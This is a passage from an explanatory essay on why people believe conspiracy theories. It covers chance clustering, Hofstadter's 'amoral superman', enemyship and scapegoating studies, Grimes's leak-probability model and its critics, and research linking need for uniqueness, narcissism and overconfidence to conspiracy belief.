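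Error management does not explain why some people believe in plots and others don't, since everyone's ancestors faced predators. People also adjust their thresholds to the situation. In Müller and Hartmann's experiment, participants knew what share of the pictures contained a face or house. They made false alarms on 15% of the noise pictures when that share was a quarter, and on 26% when it was three quarters. People who believed in conspiracies adjusted their thresholds about as much as those who didn't.

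### How often chance produces a cluster

A cluster of misfortunes makes people more suspicious than a single one. *Why conspiracy theories matter* (Douglas and Sutton, 2018) describes an experiment by van der Wal and colleagues in which participants read about an event such as the death of a journalist. They were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy if the text presented the death as one of several similar ones. That is often reasonable, because several deaths may be better evidence of a plot than one, but how much better depends on how often such clusters occur by chance.

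Suppose that notable computer outages happen independently of each other, at an average rate of one a week. The rate is invented, though it is close to Downdetector's usual count of major outages. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for the number of independent events in a fixed period, then gives the probability of exactly k outages in a week:

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

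| Outages in a week | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% |

The probability of five or more outages in a given week is about 1 in 270. Over five years, or about 260 weeks, the probability that no week has that many is 0.99634²⁶⁰, or about 39%, so the probability of at least one such week is about 61%. If any seven days in a row count as a week, instead of only Monday to Sunday, it is over 90%. People who notice a bad week do not usually count the hundreds of ordinary weeks before it. They would have been just as struck by a cluster of plane crashes or factory fires, which makes it even more likely that something will eventually seem too unusual to be chance.

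### Shared causes without a planner

The calculation assumes that outages are independent, but real ones often are not. Douglas and Sutton point out that the events behind conspiracy theories are rarely random in the way coin tosses are. Princess Diana's death, for example, had several causes, including her driver's drinking, the photographers chasing the car and the design of the tunnel. People can reject a conspiracy theory about such an event without calling it pure chance, because ordinary causes can explain it.

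Events can also go together because they share a cause, even if nobody planned them. In another study by van der Wal and colleagues, 200 Americans considered pairs of statistics that rise and fall together, such as countries' chocolate consumption and their numbers of Nobel Prizes. A third factor is often the best explanation for such pairs. Rich countries, for instance, can afford both more chocolate and more research. Participants who thought that one statistic directly caused the other tended to believe more in conspiracy theories (a standardised effect of .37). Conspiracy belief was unrelated to how far participants attributed the pairs to coincidence or to a third factor.

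A shared cause can make clusters of outages much more common. If a rush to repair software doubled the average rate from one outage a week to two, the probability of five or more in a week would rise from 0.4% to 5.3%. A week with that many outages is evidence that something connects them, but the connection could be a faulty update, a heatwave, a supplier that many companies use or a coordinated attack. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone planned them, and investigators have to examine the individual systems. An attacker may leave traces of a break-in on several of them, whereas a faulty update should affect only the systems that installed it or depend on those that did.

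## Why the plotters are imagined as all-powerful

Anyone who blames a single attacker for a week of failures at airlines, banks and software companies has to suppose that the attacker is extraordinarily capable. The best-known portrait of such an enemy is in *The Paranoid Style in American Politics*, by the American historian Richard Hofstadter (1964). Hofstadter was responding to the right-wing movement behind Barry Goldwater's presidential campaign, but he thought its style of mind was much older and not confined to the right. Earlier targets included Freemasons, Jesuits and international bankers.

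In a passage reproduced on the quotation site WIST, Hofstadter calls the imagined enemy "a perfect model of malice, a kind of amoral superman". This enemy is imagined to make history happen rather than be carried along by it like other people. He is supposed to start runs on banks, cause depressions and manufacture disasters, then enjoy the misery and profit from it. According to a commentary in Harper's Magazine's *The Paranoid Style in American Politics* (2007), the enemy may be real and hostile, and the paranoid style consists in magnifying the threat.

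Critics dispute Hofstadter's judgement of what counts as magnified. Malik (2024) argues in *On the Legacy of the Paranoid Style in American Politics* that Hofstadter was often wrong about both the paranoid style and populism. Malik also notes that Hofstadter had come to see consensus, not class conflict, as the defining feature of American history. A historian with that view could easily mistake a reasonable grievance against an elite for a delusion.

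### Power, competence and malice

The amoral superman combines power, competence and malice, which do not have to occur together. Power is the means to bring something about, such as money, high office or control of an army. Competence is the skill to plan a scheme, carry it out and conceal it. The men behind Watergate had power but lacked the competence to carry out a burglary undetected. Managers who hide a product defect may be powerful and competent without wanting to injure anyone. People who fear a superintelligent AI often imagine it as highly capable but indifferent to humans.

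The five-part definition of a conspiracy theory includes power and harmful intent but not competence. Believers often have to add competence because, if most people still accept the official account of an event, any plotters must have hidden their work well. The longer the theory goes without proof, the more skilful they must have been. Part of the superman image therefore needs no psychological explanation.

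The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule think conspiracy theorists usually overestimate how competent and discreet officials are, because governments in open societies rarely keep their actions secret for long. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) disputes this, since nobody can count the secrets that governments have kept.

### Whether a powerful enemy is reassuring

The anthropologist Ernest Becker suggested in 1969 that people would rather fear one strong enemy than admit how much of their safety depends on things they can't control. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* explains that people can at least study an enemy and perhaps defeat it. Psychologists call this hypothesis enemyship, a version of compensatory control in which a hostile person or group makes danger seem less random.

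Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild (2010), in *An Existential Function of Enemyship*, tested it in four studies.

| Study | What the researchers compared or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reminder of scattered hazards, such as natural disasters and airborne diseases | People who generally felt little control attributed more influence to a personal enemy |
| 2 | A threat to people's control over hazards | Stronger belief in the conspiratorial power of a political enemy |
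| 3 | Whether society seemed orderly or disordered | People attributed influence over their lives to an enemy especially when society seemed disordered |
| 4 | An enemy of uncertain power, after a threat to control | The world seemed less risky, and people felt more in control |

The first study measured influence by asking participants how far the enemy might be responsible for misfortunes such as lost computer files or suspicious activity in a bank account. These have nothing to do with hurricanes or germs, so participants were not simply looking for someone to blame for the hazards they had been reminded of. But thinking about disasters may have put them in a gloomy mood that made them ready to think badly of anyone.

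Gloom cannot explain why an enemy made people feel safer in the fourth study. That study is the most important one for the hypothesis, but its result is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Jolley and Douglas's experiments and the New Zealand panel both linked conspiracy theories to a lower sense of control afterwards. Perhaps an enemy reassures only people who have just been thinking about random dangers. Hofstadter expected no reassurance. He wrote, in lines reprinted by Harper's Magazine, that even partial success leaves believers feeling as powerless as before, which makes the enemy seem more terrifying.

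The larger experiments that failed to support Whitson and Galinsky give reason to doubt the second study in particular, because it depends on the same idea. But most of those experiments used the recall task, and they did not test whether a reminder of outside hazards makes an existing enemy seem stronger. Members of the original team have extended the idea. *Could two negative emotions be a positive?*, by Motro and Sullivan, for example, examines how anger at an enemy combines with anxiety. An independent repeat of the fourth study with a large sample would be stronger support than such extensions.

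### What makes a good scapegoat

Scapegoating concerns blame for one particular misfortune, rather than dangers in general as enemyship does. In *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012) define it as giving a person or group an inordinate share of the blame. They propose that people do this to feel less guilty or to regain a sense of control.

In the first of three studies, some participants read that their own harmful actions were destroying the environment, others read that the causes of the destruction were unknown, and a comparison group read neither message. Participants then rated how responsible oil companies were and how much they wanted to punish them. Both messages increased scapegoating. Guilt statistically accounted for the effect of the message about participants' own actions, and a lower sense of control accounted for the effect of the message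 about unknown causes. In the second study, reassuring people about their morality or their control changed the two effects in different ways, which suggests that scapegoating has two separate motives. In the third, the two kinds of blame also had different effects on how people saw themselves and what they intended to do.

Whether this was scapegoating is debatable, because oil companies do bear some responsibility for environmental damage. People who read about the harm done by driving are also reminded that oil companies sell the petrol, so it may be reasonable for them to blame the companies more.

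The psychologist Peter Glick, whose work Rothschild and colleagues use, suggests that imagined enemies are both powerful and malicious because a scapegoat is "viable" only if it seems both able and willing to have caused the disaster. The Nazis, for instance, pointed to the success of some Jews in banking, industry and the press when they blamed a Jewish conspiracy for Germany's collapse. How powerful a scapegoat must seem depends on the harm. In *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild and several of the same colleagues studied outrage at illegal immigrants over the hardship of working-class Americans. Few people think of illegal immigrants as powerful, but some think they are numerous enough to affect wages. A scapegoat for a world war or a pandemic must seem much more powerful, as the research on proportionality bias would also predict.

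### Hostility to the powerful

All of these accounts begin with a frightened or guilty person who makes an enemy seem stronger. The psychologists Roland Imhoff and Martin Bruder proposed in 2014 that the hostility comes first. They described conspiracy mentality as a general political attitude of disliking groups that seem powerful. If so, the plotters are imagined as powerful because people with this attitude suspect whoever seems to be in charge.

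A finding about Princess Diana fits this explanation. Alsuhibani, Shevlin and colleagues (2022), in *Why conspiracy theorists are not always paranoid*, asked 1,519 British people how plausible they found two claims: that Diana had faked her death, and that she had to be killed because the British government could not accept her relationship with a Muslim. People who found one claim more plausible tended to find the other more plausible too (r = .39), although both can't be true. They may have distrusted the official account more than they believed either claim. The correlation doesn't show that anyone firmly believed both, because it would also appear if some people rejected both and others thought each was only possible.

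Hofstadter borrowed the word "paranoid" from psychiatry, but he noted that a clinically paranoid person thinks the plot is directed at him, whereas a spokesman for the paranoid style thinks it is directed at a nation, a culture or a way of life. Later research supports the distinction. Imhoff and Pia Lamberty combined 11 data sets and found an average correlation of .36 between paranoia and conspiracy belief. In their own German survey, paranoia was more closely related to personal traits such as neuroticism, while conspiracy belief was more closely related to political attitudes such as distrust of the government.

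In three surveys, Alsuhibani and colleagues found that a statistical model with two related underlying traits fitted people's answers to questions about paranoia and conspiracies better than a model with one. This was true even after the researchers rewrote the paranoia questions in the same style as the conspiracy questions. The two traits correlated at .42 in the first survey and .46 in the second, so they shared only about a fifth of their variance. The table gives standardised effects from the second survey, adjusted for the other predictors.

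| Predictor | Paranoia | Conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| Negative self-esteem | .46 | .08 |
| Positive self-esteem | −.02 | .15 |
| Loneliness | .18 | .15 |
| Belief that powerful others control one's life | .12 | .18 |
| Score on a test of careful reasoning | −.03 | −.17 |

Paranoid people tend to have a poor opinion of themselves, but conspiracy belief is barely related to self-esteem. Both paranoia and conspiracy belief are correlated with a sense that powerful people control one's life, and the difference between the two correlations (.12 and .18) could be due to chance. Describing people who suspect the government as mildly paranoid is therefore misleading, although some of them are also paranoid.

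### Whether events go as anyone planned

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper objected to "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that to explain a social event is to find the people who wanted and planned it. He compared this view, with its all-powerful plotters, to the belief that Homer's gods controlled the Trojan War. Social life rarely works this way because actions have unintended effects. A man who urgently wants to buy a house does not want prices to rise, but he helps to raise them by entering the market. Popper accepted that conspiracies happen but held that few ultimately succeed.

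If a plan has ten necessary steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working, it has only a 35% chance of success (0.9¹⁰). With 20 steps, the chance falls to 12%. A plotter who causes depressions on schedule would need a very large number of steps to go right.

Charles Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, agrees that the theory Popper attacks is false but says that no sane person believes it. Even people who believed in a Jewish world conspiracy thought it needed influential members and bankers, and nobody would have expected much from a plot by poor old men in a Brooklyn bar. Politicians who see plots everywhere also organise counterplots, so they must think that plots can fail.

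Pigden adds that many conspiracies succeed. A coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups work. In 1688, English nobles secretly invited William of Orange to invade, and James II's officers arranged to desert him. William took the throne, and the political order he helped to found lasted. Failed plots can matter too. When communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, they hastened the end of the Soviet Union, which they wanted to preserve. A plot can also achieve many of its intermediate aims before it fails, as Lenin's did.

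Pigden's harder case is George II, who came to the throne in 1727 and delayed naming his chief minister. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by voting him a larger income than any previous king had received. He or his clever wife, Queen Caroline, may have planned this, or he may just have been slow to decide. The courtier Lord Hervey warned that historians often mistake an accident for prudence. Popper's general argument cannot settle whether the delay was planned, and Pigden would look for evidence in letters or overheard conversations.

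Pigden is right that Popper's argument does not discredit ordinary conspiracy theories, but he is too quick to say that nobody holds the extreme view. The enemy in Hofstadter's portrait and the cabal in QAnon are both imagined as controlling almost everything. Popper's objection applies more strongly the more of history a theory attributes to successful planning.

### How many people can keep a secret

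Even a perfect plan can fail if somebody talks. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published a formula for the probability L that a plot with N members has come to light by year t:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

Here p is the probability that a particular member gives the plot away in a year, whether deliberately or by accident, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The probability that none of the N members does so in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as the yearly rate of exposure.

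Suppose p, the probability that any one plotter leaks the secret in a given year, is four in a million. With 1,000 plotters, the probability of a leak in any year is about 0.004, and over ten years it is 1 − exp(−10 × 0.004), or about 4%. With 100,000 plotters, the yearly probability is 0.33, and the ten-year probability is 1 − exp(−10 × 0.33), or about 96%.

| Plotters | Exposed within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
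|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 32% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 28% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Grimes applied the model to well-known theories. He estimated that a faked moon landing would have involved the 411,000 people who worked for the American space programme at its peak, and would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. If drug companies with 714,000 employees were hiding a cure for cancer, the plot would have the same chance of exposure within 3.2 years.

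Three days after publication, a reader with the username nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out an error. Grimes had also considered plots whose members gradually die, but had put their changing yearly rate into a formula that works only for a constant one. In his graphs, the probability that a plot had already come to light rose and then fell, which is impossible. The published *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the rate over time instead:

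L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

where φ(s) is the rate at time s. The results for a constant number of plotters did not change, and plots with dying members became harder to hide than Grimes had originally estimated.

The formula also uses a probability as a rate, so its answers depend on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) counted in weeks and found that a plot involving 2.1 million telecommunications workers would have a 95% chance of exposure within 20 weeks. Counting in years instead, with the same number of people and essentially the same yearly p, gives about three years. Shorter units make the predicted exposure faster, so this flaw does not support belief in a huge plot.

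### Where the number for leaks comes from

The more serious problem is how Grimes estimated p. He used three real scandals and assumed that each had a 50% chance of having come to light by the time it did.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million | Chance of exposure for 1,000 plotters in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the NSA | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 | 4% |
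| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 | 4% |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 | 89% |

Grimes used the lowest value to be generous to the plotters. But all three plots came to light, and Hagen objects that the sample leaves out every secret that people kept. Grimes admits the possible bias but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it.

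The bias could be large. Suppose that for every plot like the NSA's, nine others of the same size stayed secret for the same six years. The chance of exposure in that time would then be 10% instead of 50%, and p would fall to about 0.6 in a million. The chance of exposure within ten years for a plot with 100,000 participants would drop from 96% to 44%. A moon hoax with 411,000 participants would still have had a 95% chance of exposure within about 14 years.

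Hagen also argues that Grimes counts too many people. The NSA's 30,000 employees did not all know about the surveillance programme, and a moon hoax might have required only a few hundred people who knew the truth. With 300 plotters and Grimes's p, the chance of exposure over 50 years is only 6%. But it is inconsistent to combine so few plotters with that p, which is low because Grimes counted whole institutions. If only people in a position to know should count, the FBI laboratory is a closer comparison, and its p gives 300 plotters a 97% chance of exposure over 50 years. With three cases and such uncertain numbers, the model can support the claim that enormous plots leak, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

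Hagen's objection about Tuskegee matters less than he suggests. Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became an effective treatment, although officials had deceived the men since 1932. Using the full 40 years lowers p only to 2.6 in a million. Hagen is right, though, that the case shows a secret can last a long time. By Grimes's own formula, a plot with 6,700 members has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years.

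The plotters' incentives matter as well as their number. Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by talking. In *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (Dentith, 2022), the philosopher M R. X. Dentith accepts this as a reason for weak suspicion of a theory, but points out that what members stand to lose or gain can change with a new government or a threat of violence. For the moon landing, there is a better argument against a fake than the number of people who would have had to keep the secret. Soviet astronomers tracked the flight, and their government had a strong motive to expose a fake.

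### Plotters who fool everyone except amateurs

In many conspiracy theories, the plotters keep nearly perfect secrecy, yet ordinary people have found them out from a photograph or a slip in an interview. These two claims conflict, and Bayes' rule can be used to measure how much.

Suppose that a strange detail, such as an odd shadow in a photograph, turns up in 20% of events that nobody plotted, 60% of careless plots and 5% of nearly perfect ones. Finding such a detail triples the odds of a careless plot compared with no plot (60 ÷ 20), but divides the odds of a nearly perfect one by four (5 ÷ 20). Finding none raises the odds of a nearly perfect plot slightly (95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2 times). A believer can treat the detail as evidence of a careless plot, or its absence as weak evidence of a nearly perfect one, but it is a mistake to count both as evidence for the same plot.

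Believers have two reasonable replies. The first is that plotters may be good at one thing and bad at another, as Nixon's staff were better at obstructing investigators than at burglary. This reply concedes that the plotters are ordinary criminals with powerful friends rather than all-powerful. The second is that plotters do not need complete secrecy. Hagen argues that it may be enough if most people disbelieve the accusation or feel unable to do anything about it.

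The Tuskegee study is a real example. Its doctors published their findings in medical journals for decades, so any interested reader could have learned what they were doing. Even so, for a long time the people who objected could not get enough others to pay attention. A group of African-American professionals sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, tried repeatedly to draw attention to the study before he succeeded in 1972.

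Anyone who proposes a theory of this kind is claiming that the plotters influence what the public notices or believes, and so needs evidence of that influence. Rejected articles, dismissed complaints and punished whistleblowers are relevant, but odd shadows are not. For example, before Snowden, the NSA employee Thomas Drake raised concerns about surveillance with Congress and then went to a newspaper reporter, and the US government prosecuted him.

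## The wish to feel special

If plotters have fooled nearly everyone, the few people who see through them must be unusually perceptive. Some psychologists think conspiracy theories appeal to people partly because they offer this flattering idea, and critics make a similar charge against people who warn of an AI catastrophe. The three-motive framework classes the wish to feel special as a social motive. But several traits could attract a person to secret knowledge, and they lead to different predictions about who believes in plots.

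### Need for uniqueness, narcissism and related traits

| Trait | Meaning | Why it might lead to conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| Need for uniqueness | The wish to be, and to be seen as, different from other people | A rare belief sets a person apart |
| Grandiose narcissism | An inflated self-image, with arrogance, a sense of entitlement and a desire for attention | Secret knowledge is a claim to superiority |
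| Vulnerable narcissism | The same entitlement and hostility, combined with insecurity and low self-esteem | The person expects ill will from others |
| Low self-esteem | A poor opinion of oneself | Plotters can take the blame for personal failures |
| Collective narcissism | The belief that one's group is exceptional and does not get the recognition it deserves | A plot by outsiders explains the lack of recognition |
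| Overconfidence | Overestimating one's own abilities or accuracy | The person trusts a first impression and does not check it |

The need for uniqueness and narcissism overlap but are not the same. A questionnaire on need for uniqueness might include the statement "being distinctive is extremely important to me", and one on narcissism "I insist on getting the respect I deserve". Someone who enjoys being odd but expects no admiration would agree only with the first statement.

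The predictions differ most clearly on whether a theory's rarity matters. People who believe a theory in order to be different should prefer one that few others accept and lose interest as it becomes popular. Collective narcissists should favour theories that accuse outsiders, however many of their compatriots agree. Overconfidence is not a wish, and an overconfident person has no particular reason to care whether a theory is rare.

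### Experiments on the need for uniqueness

*I Know Things They Don't Know!* (Lantian, Muller, Nurra and Douglas, 2017) reports four studies. In the first, people who believed more in conspiracy theories were more likely to feel that they had information about the events that few others had. This almost follows from believing, since anyone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax must also think that most people don't know the truth about it. In the second study, people with a stronger need for uniqueness believed more in conspiracy theories.

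The other two studies were experiments that used different methods to make some participants value uniqueness more than others did. In both, the group with the higher need for uniqueness believed more in conspiracies, and a small meta-analysis supported the same conclusion. These experiments are the best evidence that wanting to be different can cause conspiracy belief. But they cannot show which group changed, and experiments that compare recalling control with recalling a lack of it have the same limitation. Encouraging people to fit in might make them more reluctant to endorse an odd theory in a questionnaire, while the other group's beliefs stay the same.

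Imhoff and Lamberty (2017) reported three more studies in *Too special to be duped*, which Oxenham (2017) describes in *Believing widely doubted conspiracy theories satisfies some people's need to feel special*. In the first, 238 Americans answered questions about their need for uniqueness and conspiracy mentality, then said which of 99 conspiracy theories from the internet they believed. People with a stronger need for uniqueness endorsed the theories more. The second study found the same among 465 Americans. Half read the five best-known and five least-known theories, and the other half read the five most popular and five least popular. If people adopt theories to stand out, need for uniqueness should matter most for the obscure and unpopular ones, but Oxenham mentions only a general correlation.

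The third study tested the effect of rarity directly. Imhoff and Lamberty invented a theory that smoke detectors produce a dangerous "hypersound" and presented it to 290 people. Half were told that 81% of Germans believed it, and the other half that 81% doubted it. On average, this made no difference to how convincing people found the theory. But people who already tended to believe in conspiracies found it more convincing when they were told that most Germans doubted it.

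The result fits the uniqueness account, but the preference for the unpopular version could also come from an assumption about how plots work, without any wish to stand out. One statement in the researchers' conspiracy mentality questionnaire, which Oxenham quotes, was that secret plots shape people's lives far more than the majority realise. Someone who agrees with this expects most people to be wrong about plots, so a theory would seem more plausible to them when few people believe it. The people who responded to the figure also had a strong conspiracy mentality, but not necessarily a strong need for uniqueness.

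After the experiment, the researchers told participants that they had made the theory up. A quarter still believed it, and these people tended to have a stronger need for uniqueness. However, participants had a reason to doubt the researchers' admission, because it also revealed that the researchers had lied to them.

If conspiracy believers simply enjoyed disagreeing with the majority, they should also do so on other subjects. Pummerer, Fock and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 1,669 people (*Conspiracy beliefs and majority influence*, 2025). Participants learned what a majority or a minority thought about an ordinary issue, such as whether to build a tunnel, and then gave their own opinion or said how they would vote. Conspiracy believers were no less influenced by the majority than other people, and a meta-analysis of the experiments found no correlation between conspiracy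 belief and susceptibility to majority opinion.

Believers therefore do not seem to be contrarian in general. The uniqueness account could still explain the results if knowing about a secret plot makes people feel special but opposing a tunnel does not. The other explanation fits at least as well. People who think the public is blind to plots have no reason to reject its opinion about a tunnel, because that opinion is not evidence of a cover-up.

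### When narcissism predicts belief

Conspiracy belief correlates more strongly with narcissism than with need for uniqueness, and a wish to be unique could be one reason for the link with narcissism. Ük and Bahcekapili examined this possibility in *The relation of individual and collective narcissism and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy* (2022), which surveyed 309 Turkish psychology students, 271 of them women. Belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories correlated at .32 with grandiose narcissism and at .16 with a sense of uniqueness.

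The researchers then tested whether narcissism mattered more for students who scored high on uniqueness. They held constant the students' belief in other conspiracy theories, their religiosity and their political views.

| Student's score on uniqueness | Change in belief for each extra point of narcissism | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.04 | .79 |
| Average | 0.18 | .07 |
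| One standard deviation above average | 0.39 | .002 |

Ük and Bahcekapili conclude that narcissists believed in these theories only if they also had a high need to feel unique. But the link between narcissism and belief seems to strengthen gradually as that need rises. The estimate for students with an average need is about halfway between the estimates for low and high need, and it only just misses statistical significance. Allowing for this pattern raised the share of variance that the model explained by only one percentage point, to 52%, and the students' belief in other conspiracy theories accounted for most of that 52%.

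The questionnaire measured whether students felt unique, which is slightly different from needing to feel unique. It used statements such as "As people get to know me more, they begin to recognize my special features". Students who agree may already feel as special as they want to, so the result could mean that narcissists who are satisfied with how special they feel are the most credulous.

Collective narcissism correlated with belief (.44) more strongly than individual narcissism did. As one would expect, the correlation was higher for theories that accused outsiders, such as the claim that China released the virus deliberately (.46), than for theories about Turkish institutions (.34). For individual narcissism, the two correlations were almost the same (.30 and .28). Ük and Bahcekapili call the difference for collective narcissism marginally significant (p = .09), but their test treats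 the two correlations as if they came from different people. The same students answered both sets of questions, and a test that accounts for this gives a p-value below .01.

Narcissists may also believe in plots because they are suspicious. Cameron Kay compared several possible links between the two forms of narcissism and conspiracy belief. According to PsyPost's *Narcissists proneness to conspiracy belief*, the desire to be unique and heightened paranoia each accounted for part of the connection. A narcissist who thinks rivals are always scheming against him might readily believe that a government is scheming too, whether or not the idea makes him feel special.

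### Education and careful reasoning

More educated people tend to believe less in conspiracies, but Cosgrove and Murphy found that this depends on personality (*Narcissistic susceptibility to conspiracy beliefs exaggerated by education, reduced by cognitive reflection*, 2023). They analysed the answers of 254 people, mostly from Britain and Australia. Need for uniqueness had a standardised effect of .14 on conspiracy belief and explained 2.2% of the variance. The effects of grandiosity (.18) and vulnerable narcissism (.16) were similar. A wish to be better than others had no reliable effect (.08), although the abstract lists it among the predictors.

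Education had an effect of −.22, but the effect was weaker among people with a strong need for uniqueness. The model included an interaction of .18, which means that the effect of education rises by .18 for each standard deviation of need for uniqueness:

effect of education = −.22 + .18 × need for uniqueness (in standard deviations from the average)

For people one standard deviation below average in need for uniqueness, the effect of education is −.40, so the more educated among them believe much less in conspiracies. For people one standard deviation above average, it is −.04, so education appears to make little difference. Cosgrove and Murphy write that education made narcissistic people more likely to adopt conspiracy beliefs. By this equation, it would do so only for people more than 1.2 standard deviations above average in need for uniqueness, about one person in nine.

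Cosgrove and Murphy suggest that educated narcissists use their reasoning skills to defend what they already think. An educated person with a high opinion of himself may also feel qualified to overrule experts in other fields. Cosgrove and Murphy's second study gives some evidence that narcissists reason less carefully. It used data from 45,210 people in an international survey during the pandemic, which included a test of cognitive reflection. The obvious answer to each puzzle in the test is wrong, so people do well only if they check their first thought.

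Narcissism had a standardised effect of .27 on belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. The effect was about .38 among people who scored one standard deviation below average on the reasoning puzzles and about .16 among those one standard deviation above. Collective narcissism had a larger effect (.36), which varied less with puzzle scores, from about .42 to .30. A habit of checking claims may make less difference to someone who believes a theory out of loyalty to a group.

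The two studies measured different things, and the international survey had no question about education, so it cannot be used to check the surprising result about educated narcissists. That result comes from 254 people and needs repeating. The international figures may make two sets of answers look more closely related than they are within any one country, because they combine countries that differ in how strongly people tend to agree with questionnaire statements.

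### How these traits compare with other predictors

Correlations vary a great deal from study to study, so averages across many studies are a better guide. The table uses correlations from *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism*, a synthesis by Bettina Rottweiler and Paul Gill published by CREST, a British research centre that studies security threats. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and 50% would mean no relationship.

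| Trait or perception | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Share of variance | Of people above average on it, share above average in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | −.04 (not significant) | 0.2% | 49% |
| Need for uniqueness | .11 | 1.2% | 54% |
| Need for control | .15 | 2.3% | 55% |
| Narcissism | .23 | 5.3% | 57% |
| Collective narcissism | .30 | 9% | 60% |
| Perceived threats | .40 | 16% | 63% |
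| Perceived discrimination | .54 | 29% | 68% |

Need for uniqueness, the wish to stand out, is one of the weakest statistically significant predictors of conspiracy belief in the synthesis. The strongest is perceived discrimination, the feeling of being treated unfairly by others, which explains about 24 times as much of the variance.

There are at least two explanations for the strength of this correlation, and neither depends on a wish to feel special. First, as with powerlessness, people who think their group is treated unjustly are often right, and bad treatment may justify some suspicion. Black Americans who know about the Tuskegee study, for example, have a reason to distrust health authorities. Second, the questions overlap, because someone who thinks society treats their group unjustly is already close to thinking that powerful people intend it.

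*The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) combined 170 studies, with 158,473 participants in total. The strongest correlates of conspiracy belief were perceiving danger and threat, relying on intuition and having odd beliefs or experiences, and being antagonistic and acting superior. Narcissism includes antagonism towards other people as well as a desire for admiration, so the wish to feel special cannot explain all of its correlation with conspiracy belief. The average correlation for narcissism was .22, close to CREST's figure, while an earlier meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz found .28.

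In PsyPost's *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories*, Bowes said she was surprised that about 90% of the 52 variables in the meta-analysis predicted conspiracy belief. A correlation of .11 for one trait is therefore not unusual.

The averages are also evidence against the idea that people believe in plots because they have low self-esteem. Stasielowicz found a correlation of only −.06 between self-esteem and belief, and in the New Zealand panel study, changes in self-esteem made no difference. One possible reason is that secure people and boastful people both score high on self-esteem questionnaires. Secure people may have less need of someone to blame, while boastful people may be more inclined to believe in plots.

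Research on groups supports this explanation. Bowes and colleagues describe a study in which pride in one's group and collective narcissism both correlated positively with conspiracy belief. After the researchers accounted for the overlap between the two, collective narcissism was more strongly associated with conspiracy belief, while pride was associated with less of it. In the CREST synthesis, simply identifying with a group was unrelated to conspiracy belief (−.01). The resentment over a lack of recognition in collective narcissism therefore seems to matter more than attachment to the group. Here too, part of the correlation may be due to overlap between the questions, because believing that foreigners are conspiring against one's country is one way of believing that it doesn't get its due.

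### Believers who think they are in the majority

Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025), in *Overconfidently conspiratorial*, proposed that many people believe conspiracy theories because they overestimate their own judgement. In eight studies with 4,181 American adults, believers tended to overestimate how well they had done on tests of numeracy and perception. The link remained after the researchers accounted for analytical thinking, need for uniqueness and narcissism, and it was strongest for the most unusual theories.

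The researchers also asked people how many others agreed with them. Most people somewhat overestimate support for their own opinions, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Conspiracy believers overestimated it by a factor of more than four. Only 12% of the 150 conspiracy claims had majority support among participants, yet believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time.

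This is awkward for the uniqueness account, because people who think most others share their belief cannot value it for being rare. The smoke detector experiment avoided the problem by telling participants how many people doubted the theory. Outside an experiment, people rarely have such a figure, and if believers usually assume that most people agree with them, rarity cannot attract many of them.

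The two findings can both be true, because a person can think a belief is common but the knowledge behind it is scarce. Millions of people suspect that the Kennedy assassination was a conspiracy, but a man who has studied the bullet's path for 20 years can still feel like one of the few who understand it. In their first study, Lantian and colleagues asked about scarce information rather than rare beliefs, so the believers may also have thought that many people agreed with them.

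People may also compare themselves with a particular group. A woman who thinks 60% of the public share her belief in a conspiracy theory can feel superior to the other 40%, or to the journalists and professors who deny it. But if she mainly wants to be better than experts, "need for uniqueness" is a poor name for her motive, because a person who wants to be different should be disappointed that most people agree with her.

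Another possibility is that people are drawn to a theory because it seems rare, then spend so much time with fellow believers that it comes to seem normal. Researchers could test this by asking new and long-standing believers to estimate how many people agree with them. The existing averages also combine many kinds of believer, and rarity could attract only a minority of them. In that case, believers with a strong need for uniqueness should give lower estimates of agreement than other believers.

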